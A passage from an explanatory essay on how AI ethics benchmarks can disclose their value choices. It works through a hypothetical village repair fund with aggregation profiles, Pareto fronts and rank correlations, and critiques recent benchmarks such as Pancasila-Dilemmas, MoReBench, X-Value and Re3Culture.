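Human labels are harder to explain fully. The annotators for MACHIAVELLI had to decide whether a player treated others "unfairly", and no instructions could have told them in advance how to label every scene. If the set of scenes is fixed, the designers can publish all the labels, and readers can see what "unfairly" meant by looking at the scenes that received that label. This doesn't work when a language model judges new behaviour each time someone runs the test. The designers can publish the model's instructions and a sample of its past verdicts, but neither they nor their readers can be sure whether it will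 count a new case as unfair until it has judged that case.

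## How can a benchmark show its value choices?

Designers can show their value choices in five steps. They trace each value to something a program can measure, record where the value came from and who chose it, report every objective separately, rescore the results under rival values, and preserve disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. For example, designers might turn the village repair fund into a benchmark and test three agents on it. Each agent follows a different policy, with these benefits to the households: A (10, 8 and 1), B (5, 5 and 5) and C (7, 6 and 3).

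### Step one: trace each value to a measurement

In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy with three levels. Values are at the top, norms for respecting them in a particular setting are in the middle, and requirements that an engineer can check are at the bottom. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), one of his examples was a system for keeping chickens. The value might be animal welfare, a norm that hens need room to move, and a requirement a minimum floor area per hen.

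Designers can work down from a value by asking what it requires in this setting, or up from a requirement by asking what it is for. The second approach can uncover values that nobody wrote down. In Craftax, asking what the five-tile limit on killing hostile creatures is for leads to a norm (use force only against a threat) and then to a value (perhaps respect for life).

Designers have to choose a conception of a value before they can specify norms for it. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) uses the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees what. If it means that information should go only where people would find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the app needs rules about who may receive each kind of data. In the village, these conceptions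 lead to different rules about a list of each household's needs. The agent might have to avoid compiling the list, ask for consent before posting it, or show it to the builders but not the neighbours.

The VCIO model, from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), divides the work into four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria define when a value is fulfilled or violated, indicators are signs that a criterion is met, and observables are the levels of an indicator that someone can record. For the village, the designers might write:

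| Level | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Public benefit | Dignity |
| Criterion | Homes are safe and healthy | Nobody is humiliated |
| Indicator | Defects repaired in each home | Private needs revealed to neighbours |
| Observable | Benefit to each household, from 0 to 10 | Number of households named on a public list |

The group stresses that no level follows logically from the one above, so designers need new arguments at each step. In its example, everyone wants a lake to have good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want a low phosphate level, while more phosphate is better for the fish. The same measurement therefore counts as good or bad depending on the criterion. Similarly, naming fewer households in the village list is better for dignity, but naming more would help villagers check that the agent is treating everyone fairly.

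Even the lowest level can hide a value choice. In the group's own example for justice, one indicator asks whether developers have analysed the training data for bias. The best answer is that they have ensured both demographic parity and equality of odds. Under demographic parity, a system selects the same share of each group. Under equality of odds, it selects qualified people at the same rate in each group, and likewise unqualified people. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and the system selects a share $t$ of qualified people and a share $f$ of unqualified people. The two groups' selection rates are then

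$$0.6t + 0.4f \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3t + 0.7f$$

These are equal only if $t = f$, in which case being qualified makes no difference to a person's chances. A useful system therefore can't get the best answer here, and its developers have to choose which kind of equality to give up. The group does describe its tables as work in progress and expects others to negotiate the details.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, add a level of principles between values and criteria, because values describe what is good and principles guide action. They tried the extended model on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on face-swapping software, and they argue that designers have to adapt the model to each use.

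### Step two: record the source, the population and who decided

Each value and rule needs a source, such as a law, a survey, a moral theory or the designers' own opinion. If people supplied the judgments, the designers should say who these people were (the reference population) and how they were recruited. Researchers often leave this out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of attempts to make AI reflect diverse values, marks several entries as defining an objective or perspective without specifying any human reference.

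Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, give more detail in their audit of data that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. Five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan labelled 6,501 examples by the value each expressed. They first all labelled the same 200 examples and reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 68% of the final labels concerned seeking information or gaining knowledge, and 3% concerned justice and rights. Readers can see who labelled the data and how consistently, but colleagues who have discussed a set of categories at length may agree with one another more than outsiders would. The 3% may also only mean that few users asked about justice.

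The designers should also record who settled disputes and what each dispute was about. Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about a value's relevance, importance, conception and specification, and all four could occur on a panel for the village benchmark. One member might think dignity has nothing to do with roof repairs, another that it matters less than the total benefit, and a third that it means having a sound home. A fourth might agree that humiliation is the problem but think that using house numbers instead of names would prevent it. Asking villagers how they would feel about house numbers might settle the dispute about specification, but not the one about relevance. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful, so the record should mention anyone affected who had no seat on the panel.

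### Is the answer a prediction or a derivation?

The source also determines what makes an answer correct. If the source is a population $\pi$, a system has to predict the distribution of that population's judgments $j$ on question $q$, which Kierans and colleagues write as $P(j \mid q, \pi)$. If the source is a moral theory $T$, the system has to give one judgment $j$ and a justification $r$ that validly derives $j$ from $T$.

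Let $q$ be "Which policy should the fund follow?" Suppose 55% of the villagers choose A, 15% choose B and 30% choose C. A system that predicts these percentages is correct by the first standard.

Now let $T$ be the theory that the fund should do as much as possible for the worst-off household. A valid $r$ would be that the lowest benefits are 1, 5 and 3, so the answer is B, although 85% of the villagers disagree with it. If a system answers "B, because it has the largest total", its judgment is right but its justification is invalid, since B has the smallest total. A benchmark that checked only $j$ would give both answers full marks.

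Kierans and colleagues therefore want researchers to score reasoning separately from verdicts. They compared nine benchmarks, and none had all three elements they consider necessary: a shared vocabulary of norms, an evaluation of the reasoning, and a test of whether the system can identify the morally relevant features of a case. They also warn that scoring the reasoning can reward the wrong behavior. One benchmark awards points for meeting items on a checklist and corrects for length so that answers don't score higher just for being long. This rewards a model for meeting the items as briefly as possible without showing how it reasoned.

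### Step three: report every objective and the Pareto front

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a benchmark multi-objective if it reports every system's score on every objective and lets users combine the scores in different ways. The top of its leaderboard is the whole Pareto front instead of a single winner. Designers may still publish a combined score if they also publish the formula and the separate scores, so that others can propose a different formula.

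In the village benchmark, each household's benefit could be an objective. Agents A, B and C are all on the Pareto front. If a fourth agent produced benefits of 4, 5 and 5, B would dominate it, and readers could reject it without deciding whose benefit matters most. Ghasemi and Crowley fault an earlier experiment for not reporting the Pareto front for trade-offs involving virtue. That experiment used a penalty to steer an agent toward honest conduct in a game inspired by *Papers, Please*.

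The Pareto front becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. Suppose 20 agents have unrelated scores on ten objectives. The chance that a given agent beats another on all ten is 1 in 1,024. There are 380 possible pairings of winner and loser, so on average fewer than one agent would lose to another on every objective, and nearly all 20 would be on the front. Real moral scores are probably related, which would shorten the front, but designers with many objectives will usually need another way to narrow the choice.

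The village designers should also show how often each household received nothing, because averages can hide how harms cluster, as Singh and colleagues found in Craftax.

### Step four: rescore every policy under several profiles

A value profile is a complete rule for turning separate results into a ranking. It must specify what each value means and how much it counts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines these separately. A value's "grounding" is its computable meaning, which becomes one component of the reward vector, while a person's "value system" is the set of weights on those components. Two people may give safety the same weight even though one measures it by accidents and the other by deaths.

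Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn both from people's behaviour, but one of their simulations shows why an explicit statement can be better. In a route-choice task modelled on Shanghai's roads, correlations between values made the weights hard to learn. If the quickest road is usually also the safest, choosing it doesn't reveal whether the driver cared about speed or safety.

The village designers could declare three profiles: highest total benefit, highest benefit for the worst-off household, and highest product of the benefits. They would then apply all three to the same results.

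| Profile | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | B |
| Worst-off | B | C | A |
| Product | C | B | A |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. For each pair of policies, we check whether both rankings put the same policy ahead. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{total number of pairs}}$$

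The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The three policies form three pairs, and the next table shows which policy in each pair ranks higher under each profile.

| Pair | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | C |
| B and C | C | B | C |

- Sum and worst-off disagree about every pair, so $\tau = (0 - 3)/3 = -1$.
- Sum and product agree only that C beats B, so $\tau = (1 - 2)/3 = -1/3$.
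- Worst-off and product agree about two pairs and disagree about B and C, so $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 = +1/3$.

Switching from the sum to the worst-off profile therefore reverses the entire ranking. The tau of +1/3 is much less informative, because two random rankings of three policies would score at least that high half the time. Tau also doesn't depend on where in the rankings a disagreement occurs. With ten policies, two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two have a tau of about 0.96, yet they have different winners. Designers should therefore report the winners too. They should also report the margins. C beats B on the product by only 126 to 125, so a tiny change in the measurements could reverse that result.

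Three profiles may also miss what happens between them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury-pluralistic benchmark, in which designers choose a jury of people, model how each would rate an outcome, and combine the ratings with an explicit formula. One family of formulas has an adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, for aversion to inequality. If $j_1$ to $j_n$ are the benefits to $n$ households, then

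$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha} + j_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \cdots + j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. At 1, where the formula needs a special case, it becomes the $n$th root of the product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the lowest benefit. Calculating it for the village gives:

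| Value of $\alpha$ | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.64 | A, C, B |
| About 0.64 to 0.70 | C, A, B |
| About 0.70 to 1.04 | C, B, A |
| Above about 1.04 | B, C, A |

C ranks first under one of the three named profiles, but only over a narrow range of $\alpha$. The second row contains a ranking that none of the named profiles produced.

Rescoring takes little work when designers publish the raw results, or when users can change the norms, as they can in Rosen and colleagues' MoralityGym. But rescoring only helps people choose among existing policies. An agent trained to maximise the sum may do badly under the worst-off profile even though the same training method would have worked well with a different reward.

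### Step five: keep disagreement as a distribution

Suppose 60% of villagers say the agent must not post the list of needs and 40% say it may. If the designers record only the majority answer, a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. A model that predicts the 60–40 split describes the villagers' views more accurately, but the designers can't score that prediction against a single answer. They should keep all the answers and, where privacy allows, some information about who gave them. If the 60% who object are the households that need repairs, their objection may deserve more attention than their number alone would justify.

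Sorensen and colleagues found a difference between models that a majority-answer key could miss. They gave language models survey questions that people in several countries had answered, and compared the models before and after alignment training. They measured how far each model's answers were from the human answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. For one model from Google's Gemma family, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after training, and from American respondents it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Nearly all the models they tested moved further from the human answers. These models are now old, but the method still works on newer ones.

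A model that reproduces a population's disagreement is useful for predicting opinion, but an agent should not vary its actions in the same proportions. Nobody would want the village agent to post the list on 40% of days. Sorensen and colleagues warn against such randomness where people need tight control over a system's behaviour. The distribution of answers also reflects carelessness and changes of mind, so designers should ask some people the same question again a few weeks later.

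AI judges also disagree with one another. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked several language models to rate how strongly texts expressed particular values, from −10 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. The models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value, at a rate of 48%. The rate fell to 29% when the models compared texts with one another and the researchers calculated scores from the comparisons. These scores also matched human labels of which text in a pair expressed a value more strongly more often than the direct ratings did (84.2% against 77.4%). A rate of 29% is still high enough that designers who use AI judges should publish the spread of the judges' verdicts.

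### A value statement for the village fund

After these steps, the designers could summarize the main choices in a short value statement. The panel, survey and date below are invented.

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The benchmark compares agents that divide repairs among three households. It does not test honesty or how they treat people outside the village. |
| Benefit | Two builders and a nurse scored safer and healthier homes from 0 (no improvement) to 10. |
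| Fixed limit | An agent fails if it publicly reveals a household's needs. No setting turns this off, because the panel believes that nobody should have to accept humiliation to get help. All three agents passed. |
| Results | The benefits were 10, 8 and 1 for A; 5, 5 and 5 for B; and 7, 6 and 3 for C. All three policies are on the Pareto front. |
| Rankings | By sum: A, C, B. By worst-off household: B, C, A. By product: C, B, A, with B only one point behind C. |
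| Disagreement | Of 40 adult villagers, 18 preferred B, 14 preferred C and 8 preferred A. |
| Who decided | Five villagers chose the profiles before seeing any results. One wanted to reward households that had paid into the fund. |
| Left out | The designers had no records of past payments or earlier needs, so the rankings do not measure desert or need. |
| Next review | March 2028, or sooner if a household asks for one. |

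The statement gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, the member who wanted to reward contributions can ask the designers to collect payment records. A review date is useful because values and their meanings can change after people start using a technology. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, glasses with a camera that people felt invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Its designers had to think about privacy in shared spaces as well as privacy of information.

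### What the *Nature* roadmap asks for

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing the moral competence of language models. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, explains in his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), that a model can give good moral answers without being morally competent, because competence requires basing those answers on morally relevant considerations.

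Models may have seen existing test questions and commentary on them during training, so the roadmap calls for unfamiliar questions that can reveal when a model gives the expected answer without understanding. Researchers should also repeat each scenario with different wording and formats. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list. A third kind of test varies the details of the situation. For example, whether it is acceptable to lie to one's spouse may depend on whether the lie hides a surprise party, but not on whether it is Monday.

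Designers who use such a test must decide which details are morally relevant, and that decision is itself a value choice. Suppose they change the village scenario so that the third household paid for half the fund. A model that rewards contributions should now give that household more, while one that considers only who is worst off should give the same answer as before. The designers can't mark either response as an error until they state which profile applies. Changing the day of the week is a safer test because no profile in the statement depends on it.

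Haas and colleagues write that moral pluralism "demands a new standard" for AI systems in use around the world. May and colleagues suggest that this may eventually require a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Each local evaluation would still need a value statement, since people within a culture disagree about which details matter.

### Testing whether a system can change profiles

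A system could also let its users choose the profile. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark trade-off steerable if it tests how well one model can follow different trade-offs on request. If $F$ is the set of declared profiles and $M_f$ is the model steered to profile $f$, one possible score is

$$\sum_{f \in F} f(M_f)$$

A steerable village agent would follow A when users asked for the highest sum, B for the worst-off household and C for the product. It would score 19 + 5 + 126 = 150. An agent that always followed B would score 15 + 5 + 125 = 145, so steerability would seem to add very little. But if we replace the sum with the average and the product with its cube root, which leaves every profile's ranking the same, the steerable agent scores about 16.3 and the other scores 15, a lead of 9% instead of 3%. Designers have to state these scales as well. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge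 that this kind of benchmark is incompatible with the view, held by many value pluralists, that some values can't be traded off at all.

They knew of no standard benchmark of this type for language models in 2024. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also found none and adapted two existing datasets, one of which contains moral rules of thumb. Each question has several responses scored on different values, and the model has to pick the one that fits a requested profile. In one published example, one response scores high on most of the moral values and the other scores low. An item like this tests a trade-off only if the low-scoring response is better in some other way.

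*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examines which objectives conflict enough to need an adjustable trade-off and which a single model can satisfy together. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model can express a value at a requested strength and found that steering worked better in some directions than in others.

Other researchers have worked on what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An earlier system used one model to summarise the answers of several community-specific models, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to produce the full range of answers. Overton pluralism suits a chatbot better than an agent that has to act. The village agent, for example, can describe all three policies but carry out only one.

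### Choosing the profile that flatters

The developer of A could advertise that its agent came first for total benefit and omit its results under the other profiles. The developers of B and C could do the same, and all three would be telling the truth. More profiles make this easier. If ten agents are equally good and the winner under each of 20 profiles is independently random, each agent has an 88% chance of winning at least one.

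Designers can make this harder by publishing the profiles before anyone enters and requiring entrants to report all the results together. Sorensen and colleagues' rule that a combined score must appear alongside the separate objectives also helps. A's developer could still argue for the sum, but readers would see that the third household gets a benefit of only 1. Reporting results for the full range of $\alpha$ would prevent C's developer from presenting a win over a narrow range as a general one.

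A biased designer could still choose the profiles to suit a favourite agent. If every profile on the list had an $\alpha$ below 0.64, A would win under all of them. People with no agent in the competition should therefore be able to add profiles. Keeping the profile secret would not solve the problem, because designers could favour an agent without anyone noticing.

### Can people still compare scores?

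If every team writes its own value statement, a score of 0.8 may mean very different things on different benchmarks. Kierans and colleagues already see this problem among benchmarks that test moral theories. Each team writes its own norms, so later researchers can't easily build on earlier results. Kierans and colleagues want experts to develop shared descriptions of the main theories and datasets that show how to apply those theories.

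Value statements make these existing differences easier to find. If two teams also publish their raw results, anyone can apply one team's profile to the other's data, provided both recorded the necessary information. The village data, for example, can't support a ranking by desert because nobody recorded who paid into the fund.

Standardisation can also hide value choices. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposes a label like the ones for energy efficiency, with ratings for justice, privacy and four other values. Buyers could compare products quickly, but a single rating for justice would hide the choice between demographic parity and equality of odds. A shared set of scenarios with several published profiles would take longer to read but would keep that choice visible.

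### When the statement is only paperwork

Companies may treat a value statement as another form to fill in. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that requirements about process alone may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. One of its indicators for justice is whether a system's developers have a way to include the people affected. A company could meet with these people every month, ignore everything they said, and still give the best answer on this indicator. The group therefore combines questions about process with requirements that people can check in the system itself.

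Outsiders can test a statement by trying to reproduce the published ranking from the statement and the raw results. "We value fairness" fails because A, B or C could finish first under it. "We rank policies by the benefit to the worst-off household" passes, and if the designers published A as the winner, anyone could see that they had broken their own rule. This test doesn't show whether a survey was honest or whether the panel listened to the villagers, so someone outside the team should also check a sample of the original records.

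The effort that goes into explaining a benchmark's value choices should depend on what is at stake. The AI Ethics Impact Group sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much harm a system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. Uses in the lowest class need no ethical assessment, and in the highest class nobody should rely on an automated decision. A small research game might need only a paragraph about its rewards, while designers of a benchmark for hospital robots should expect patients and nurses to ask about every rule.

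## What happens when a benchmark names its moral source?

Several recent benchmarks name the source of their values, such as Indonesia's state principles, five moral theories or an international survey. They all test language models rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning. A named source gives critics something to check, but someone still has to interpret it, and the people it is supposed to represent may not accept it.

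### State principles and public opinion

Pancasila, Indonesia's official ideology, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) used these principles in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* to test whether language models share Indonesian values. They collected 279,362 headlines that the news site Kompas ran in 2024, removed near-duplicates, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out 2,075 stories that seemed to contain a dilemma. GPT-4o then turned each story into a scenario with four possible actions and assigned it to one of the five principles. Two Indonesian doctoral students checked the results and rejected 241, leaving 1,834.

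No action counts as correct. Five people answered each question, from a pool of 185 Indonesians who came from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups. Suppose three of the five choose action A, one chooses B and one chooses C. A model would then get these scores:

| Model's choice | Agreement score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 had the best averages among about 50 models, with 0.515 for agreement and 0.73 for majority. Supryadi and colleagues interpret the models' scores as "substantial misalignment" with the Indonesian public.

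That conclusion is too strong. Because the respondents disagreed, a model that always chose the most popular action would have an agreement score of only 0.616, and GPT-5.4 reached about 84% of that maximum. If the most popular action wins an average of 61.6% of five votes, two respondents picked at random can agree at most 49% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly picked respondent 51.5% of the time, so it was closer to the respondents than they were to one another.

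Panels of five also miss many opinions. If 10% of Indonesians hold a view, there is a 59% chance that a random panel of five will include nobody who holds it. Supryadi and colleagues call the small number of respondents a key limitation, but say that five people choosing among four options gave a fair spread of answers.

The benchmark also combines official principles with ordinary people's choices, and these can conflict. The researchers tested each model with a prompt that told it to answer as a citizen who practises Pancasila, and with a plain prompt that just asked the question. Most models matched the respondents slightly better with the plain prompt. GPT-5.4's agreement score was 0.515 with the plain prompt and 0.503 with the Pancasila prompt, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was higher with the Pancasila prompt, at 0.504 compared with 0.425. Supryadi and colleagues suspect that many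 models understand Pancasila poorly.

Another possibility is that the models understood Pancasila but the respondents didn't apply it. The paper describes the respondents only as choosing among four actions. Suppose a question is about whether a farmer should give up land for a national road. The definition of unity that GPT-4o used to sort the questions includes putting the nation's interests above those of individuals or groups. If three respondents would keep the land and two would give it up, a model that follows the principle scores 0.4 and one that ignores it scores 0.6. Readers can't tell from the score whether a model misunderstood Pancasila or followed it more closely than the respondents did.

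Some Indonesians reject part of the doctrine. An atheist, for example, doesn't accept the first principle. The researchers recorded each respondent's religion, but if an atheist took part, the average would hide that person's answers. The principles also have unequal weight in the overall score, because 552 questions concern democracy and 92 concern religion. These numbers reflect what one news site covered in one year and what GPT-4o classified as a dilemma, not a judgment that democracy matters six times as much as religion.

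Models had the most trouble with questions about religion and unity, which Supryadi and colleagues attribute to the questions' dependence on local context. The trouble with unity may be partly because respondents disagreed most about those questions, which lowers the highest possible score. When asked to answer in their own words, most models proposed a cooperative solution over 75% of the time, while people's choices were more varied. But the people had chosen from four fixed actions, which usually represented four different ways of handling conflict, so the two groups did different tasks.

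### Five theories and a checklist

A benchmark can avoid the conflict between doctrine and opinion by testing only whether a model can apply a doctrine. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with five theories, each tied to a particular philosopher.

| Theory | What it asks people to do |
|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles that everyone could follow, and never use people merely as means |
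| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Choose the act with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a person of good character would |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested people would rationally agree to |

This part of the project, MoReBench-Theory, contains 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory. The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write checklists of what a good answer should include or avoid. In the case of the dying man who asks whether his son has called, a Benthamite checklist might reward weighing the comfort a lie would bring, and a Kantian one asking whether everyone could lie in such situations.

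Each item on a checklist has a weight from −3 to +3. A response earns an item's weight by including something desirable or avoiding something undesirable, and its score is the share of the total weight that it earns. If the weights are 3, 2 and −3, a response that meets the first item, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 of 8 points, or 75%. A language model checks whether a response meets each item. When tested against the decisions of human experts, it had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 76% in its weakest category.

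Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning and 64.8% on Benthamite reasoning, but only 58.0% on Aristotelian and 56.7% on Gauthierian reasoning. The gaps between models were larger. On Aristotelian virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. Chiu and colleagues say the averages show "partiality" toward Kant and Bentham, and suggest that these theories appear more often in academic writing or that training methods favour them.

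Each theory has its own scenarios and checklists, and the averages may differ simply because the Aristotelian set is harder. The researchers' statistical analysis adjusts for differences between models but not for differences in difficulty between theories. Writing five checklists for each scenario would have made the comparison fairer. Even a fair comparison would only show which theories a model can apply when told to, not which ones it favours.

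The larger part of *MoReBench* contains 1,000 scenarios and names no theory, but its scoring still favors some moral views over others. In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back because a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The checklist gives 3 points for a clear conclusion, but an answer loses out on 3 points if it claims that one option is "universally the correct option". This puts absolute rules at a disadvantage, since someone who believes that nobody may ever risk a climber's life for research would lose those points for saying so.

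Chiu and colleagues checked whether their checklists favour particular conclusions. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote good arguments for opposite decisions, and the two sides' arguments received nearly equal average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. This is some evidence that the checklists don't favour particular decisions, but it doesn't show that they are neutral between moral theories, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can reach the same decision for different reasons.

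All five theories are Western, like most of those in the earlier tests that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. These facts matter more for the 1,000 scenarios, where the experts decided what counts as good moral reasoning in general, than for MoReBench-Theory, where the task is to reason as Bentham would.

### Who decides that a question is settled?

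Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, tried to separate settled moral questions from open ones. Their benchmark, X-Value, contains 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages. The tested system must judge whether each answer is "values-appropriate". The questions came from sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, and the answers came from people or language models, including models without safety restrictions.

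Native speakers first decided whether each issue was global or regional, and whether it was a matter of consensus or pluralism. They then labelled the answers. An answer on a matter of consensus must firmly support the accepted position, while one on a matter of pluralism should be balanced, and covering two mainstream views is enough. Every answer must also pass four checks for problems such as false facts and insults, and failing any one of them makes it inappropriate.

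The guidelines give "locally enacted and effective written laws" as an example of regional consensus. Suppose a country's law punishes gay couples, and an answer reads, "This law is unjust, and parliament should repeal it."

| How the annotators classify the issue | Probable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global consensus on basic human rights | Appropriate | It defends a basic right |
| Regional consensus shown by written law | Inappropriate | It opposes the law |
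| Pluralism | Inappropriate | It presents only one view |

Chen and colleagues themselves use attitudes to LGBT issues as an example of how the United States differs from many Arab countries. The labels "global" and "regional" are meant to accommodate such differences, but whoever labels this law decides the answer. Written law is also weak evidence of agreement, since parliaments pass laws over strong opposition and some governments pass them without holding free elections. Treating a law as proof of consensus excludes its critics from that consensus, no matter how many there are.

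The quality checks could also discourage dissent. Each group of 50 items included 10 answers that three language models had unanimously judged inappropriate. Annotators met the standard only if they rejected more than 95% of these answers, so a native speaker who disagreed with the models about one in ten would have failed. Five language models then rechecked only the answers that people had approved, and sent an answer back if at least four models objected. Both procedures push labels toward "inappropriate". The researchers also replaced any item on which two annotators couldn't resolve a disagreement with a third person's help.

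The published accuracy figures imply that about 65% of the answers are labeled "inappropriate", so a system that rejected everything would be right about 65% of the time. Ten leading models scored between 69% and 76% with only a short definition of appropriate values, and between 74% and 83% with the full rules. The rules also changed the kind of mistake the models made. GPT-5.2 approved 92% of the appropriate answers without the rules and only 37% with them. This is predictable when failing any one of seven checks makes an answer inappropriate. If a judge wrongly objects 10% of the time at each check, independently, a good answer has only a 48% chance of passing.

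Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that current models aren't accurate enough to judge values automatically. Their separate labels for scope, consensus and each check are still useful, because a critic who thinks the annotators misclassified an issue can find that decision.

### A country is not a culture

When Chen and colleagues tested models, they told each one to act as an expert from a particular place. For most languages, the place was a single country: Spain for Spanish, Brazil for Portuguese, France for French and Pakistan for Urdu. Most Spanish speakers live in Latin America, so choosing Spain leaves most of them out. Chen and colleagues write that their languages cover more than 68% of the world's population, but that figure counts all speakers of those languages, including people whose values the benchmark may not reflect.

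The choice of moral source affects scores. GPT-5.4 rejected several Spanish answers that supported reproductive rights because they left out opposing views. The annotators had approved those answers, and Chen and colleagues explain that Spanish law and mainstream opinion have settled the matter. But abortion laws differ greatly among Spanish-speaking countries, and some people in Spain also oppose abortion. The same rejection could be a mistake in a test for Spain and reasonable in a test for all Spanish speakers.

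In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, Re3Culture, from the answers of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values, then chose realistic questions, ranked the values that mattered to each question and wrote a response.

On one of the questionnaires, the average difference between groups within a culture, such as older and younger people, was 0.306, while the average difference between cultures was 0.354, only about 16% larger. A benchmark based on a survey of only young people in Tokyo could therefore misrepresent Japan almost as badly as one based on a survey of another country. National samples are still useful, since Yao and colleagues also found that a small random sample from the right community was a better guide than a full sample from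 a different one.

They also asked people to answer twice, once for themselves and once for what their community expects. The two answers can differ. Suppose everyone in a village privately thinks a widow may work outside the home, but believes the neighbours disapprove. A benchmark based on what people say their community expects will penalise a robot for helping her find a job, although nobody objects. Asking people for their own views would avoid this mistake. But a visitor who doesn't want to give offence may need to know what people expect of one another, so designers should choose the question to suit the purpose and state which one they asked.

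Language models are a poor substitute for either kind of answer. When the researchers told models to imitate members of a community, their answers varied less than real people's. The answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves, and they matched people under 45 better than older people. This weakens one of Chen and colleagues' arguments that cultures judge differently, for which they had Gemini play people from ten countries and found that judgments from any two countries matched less than 90% of the time. Those results may reflect Gemini's stereotypes as much as real differences between the countries.

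Re3Culture let participants answer only questions that they rated highly for importance, realism and cultural distinctiveness. The distinctiveness requirement biases the collection toward questions on which people expect cultures to differ, so it can't show how often cultures agree.

### A position instead of a grade

Johnson (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* that evaluation should describe a model's values instead of judging them. Johnson's World Values Benchmark takes questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes, and compares a model's answers with those of each country. It asks the model each question in several wordings, averages how likely the model is to give each answer, and corrects for any bias toward particular answer words.

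Johnson measures the gap between two sets of answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P(x)$ is the share of a country's respondents who give answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the model's probability of giving it, one form of the measure is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's answer probabilities match the country's shares. If a model has a 70% chance of answering "yes" to a question, its divergence is about 0.02 from a country where 60% say "yes" and about 0.53 from one where 20% do. The model Johnson tested was closest to Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from the Netherlands, on whether people would object to having gay neighbours. The thesis also places two versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on the survey's "cultural map", which positions countries by how traditional or secular they are and by how much they value self-expression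 over security.

This method suits someone who wants to know whose attitudes a model resembles. Unlike a majority answer, the divergence also reflects how divided a country is. But the method can't be used to decide whether a landlord should let the model screen tenants. A landlord who thinks that gay tenants deserve equal treatment everywhere will regard a large divergence from the Netherlands on that question as a fault, but needs a moral standard to explain why, which the method doesn't provide.

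The method also involves less visible choices, such as which questions to include in the survey. The map combines the answers to a few of those questions into two coordinates, so two models can occupy the same point and still disagree about a particular question. It also shows each country as a single point, an average that hides disagreements within the country.

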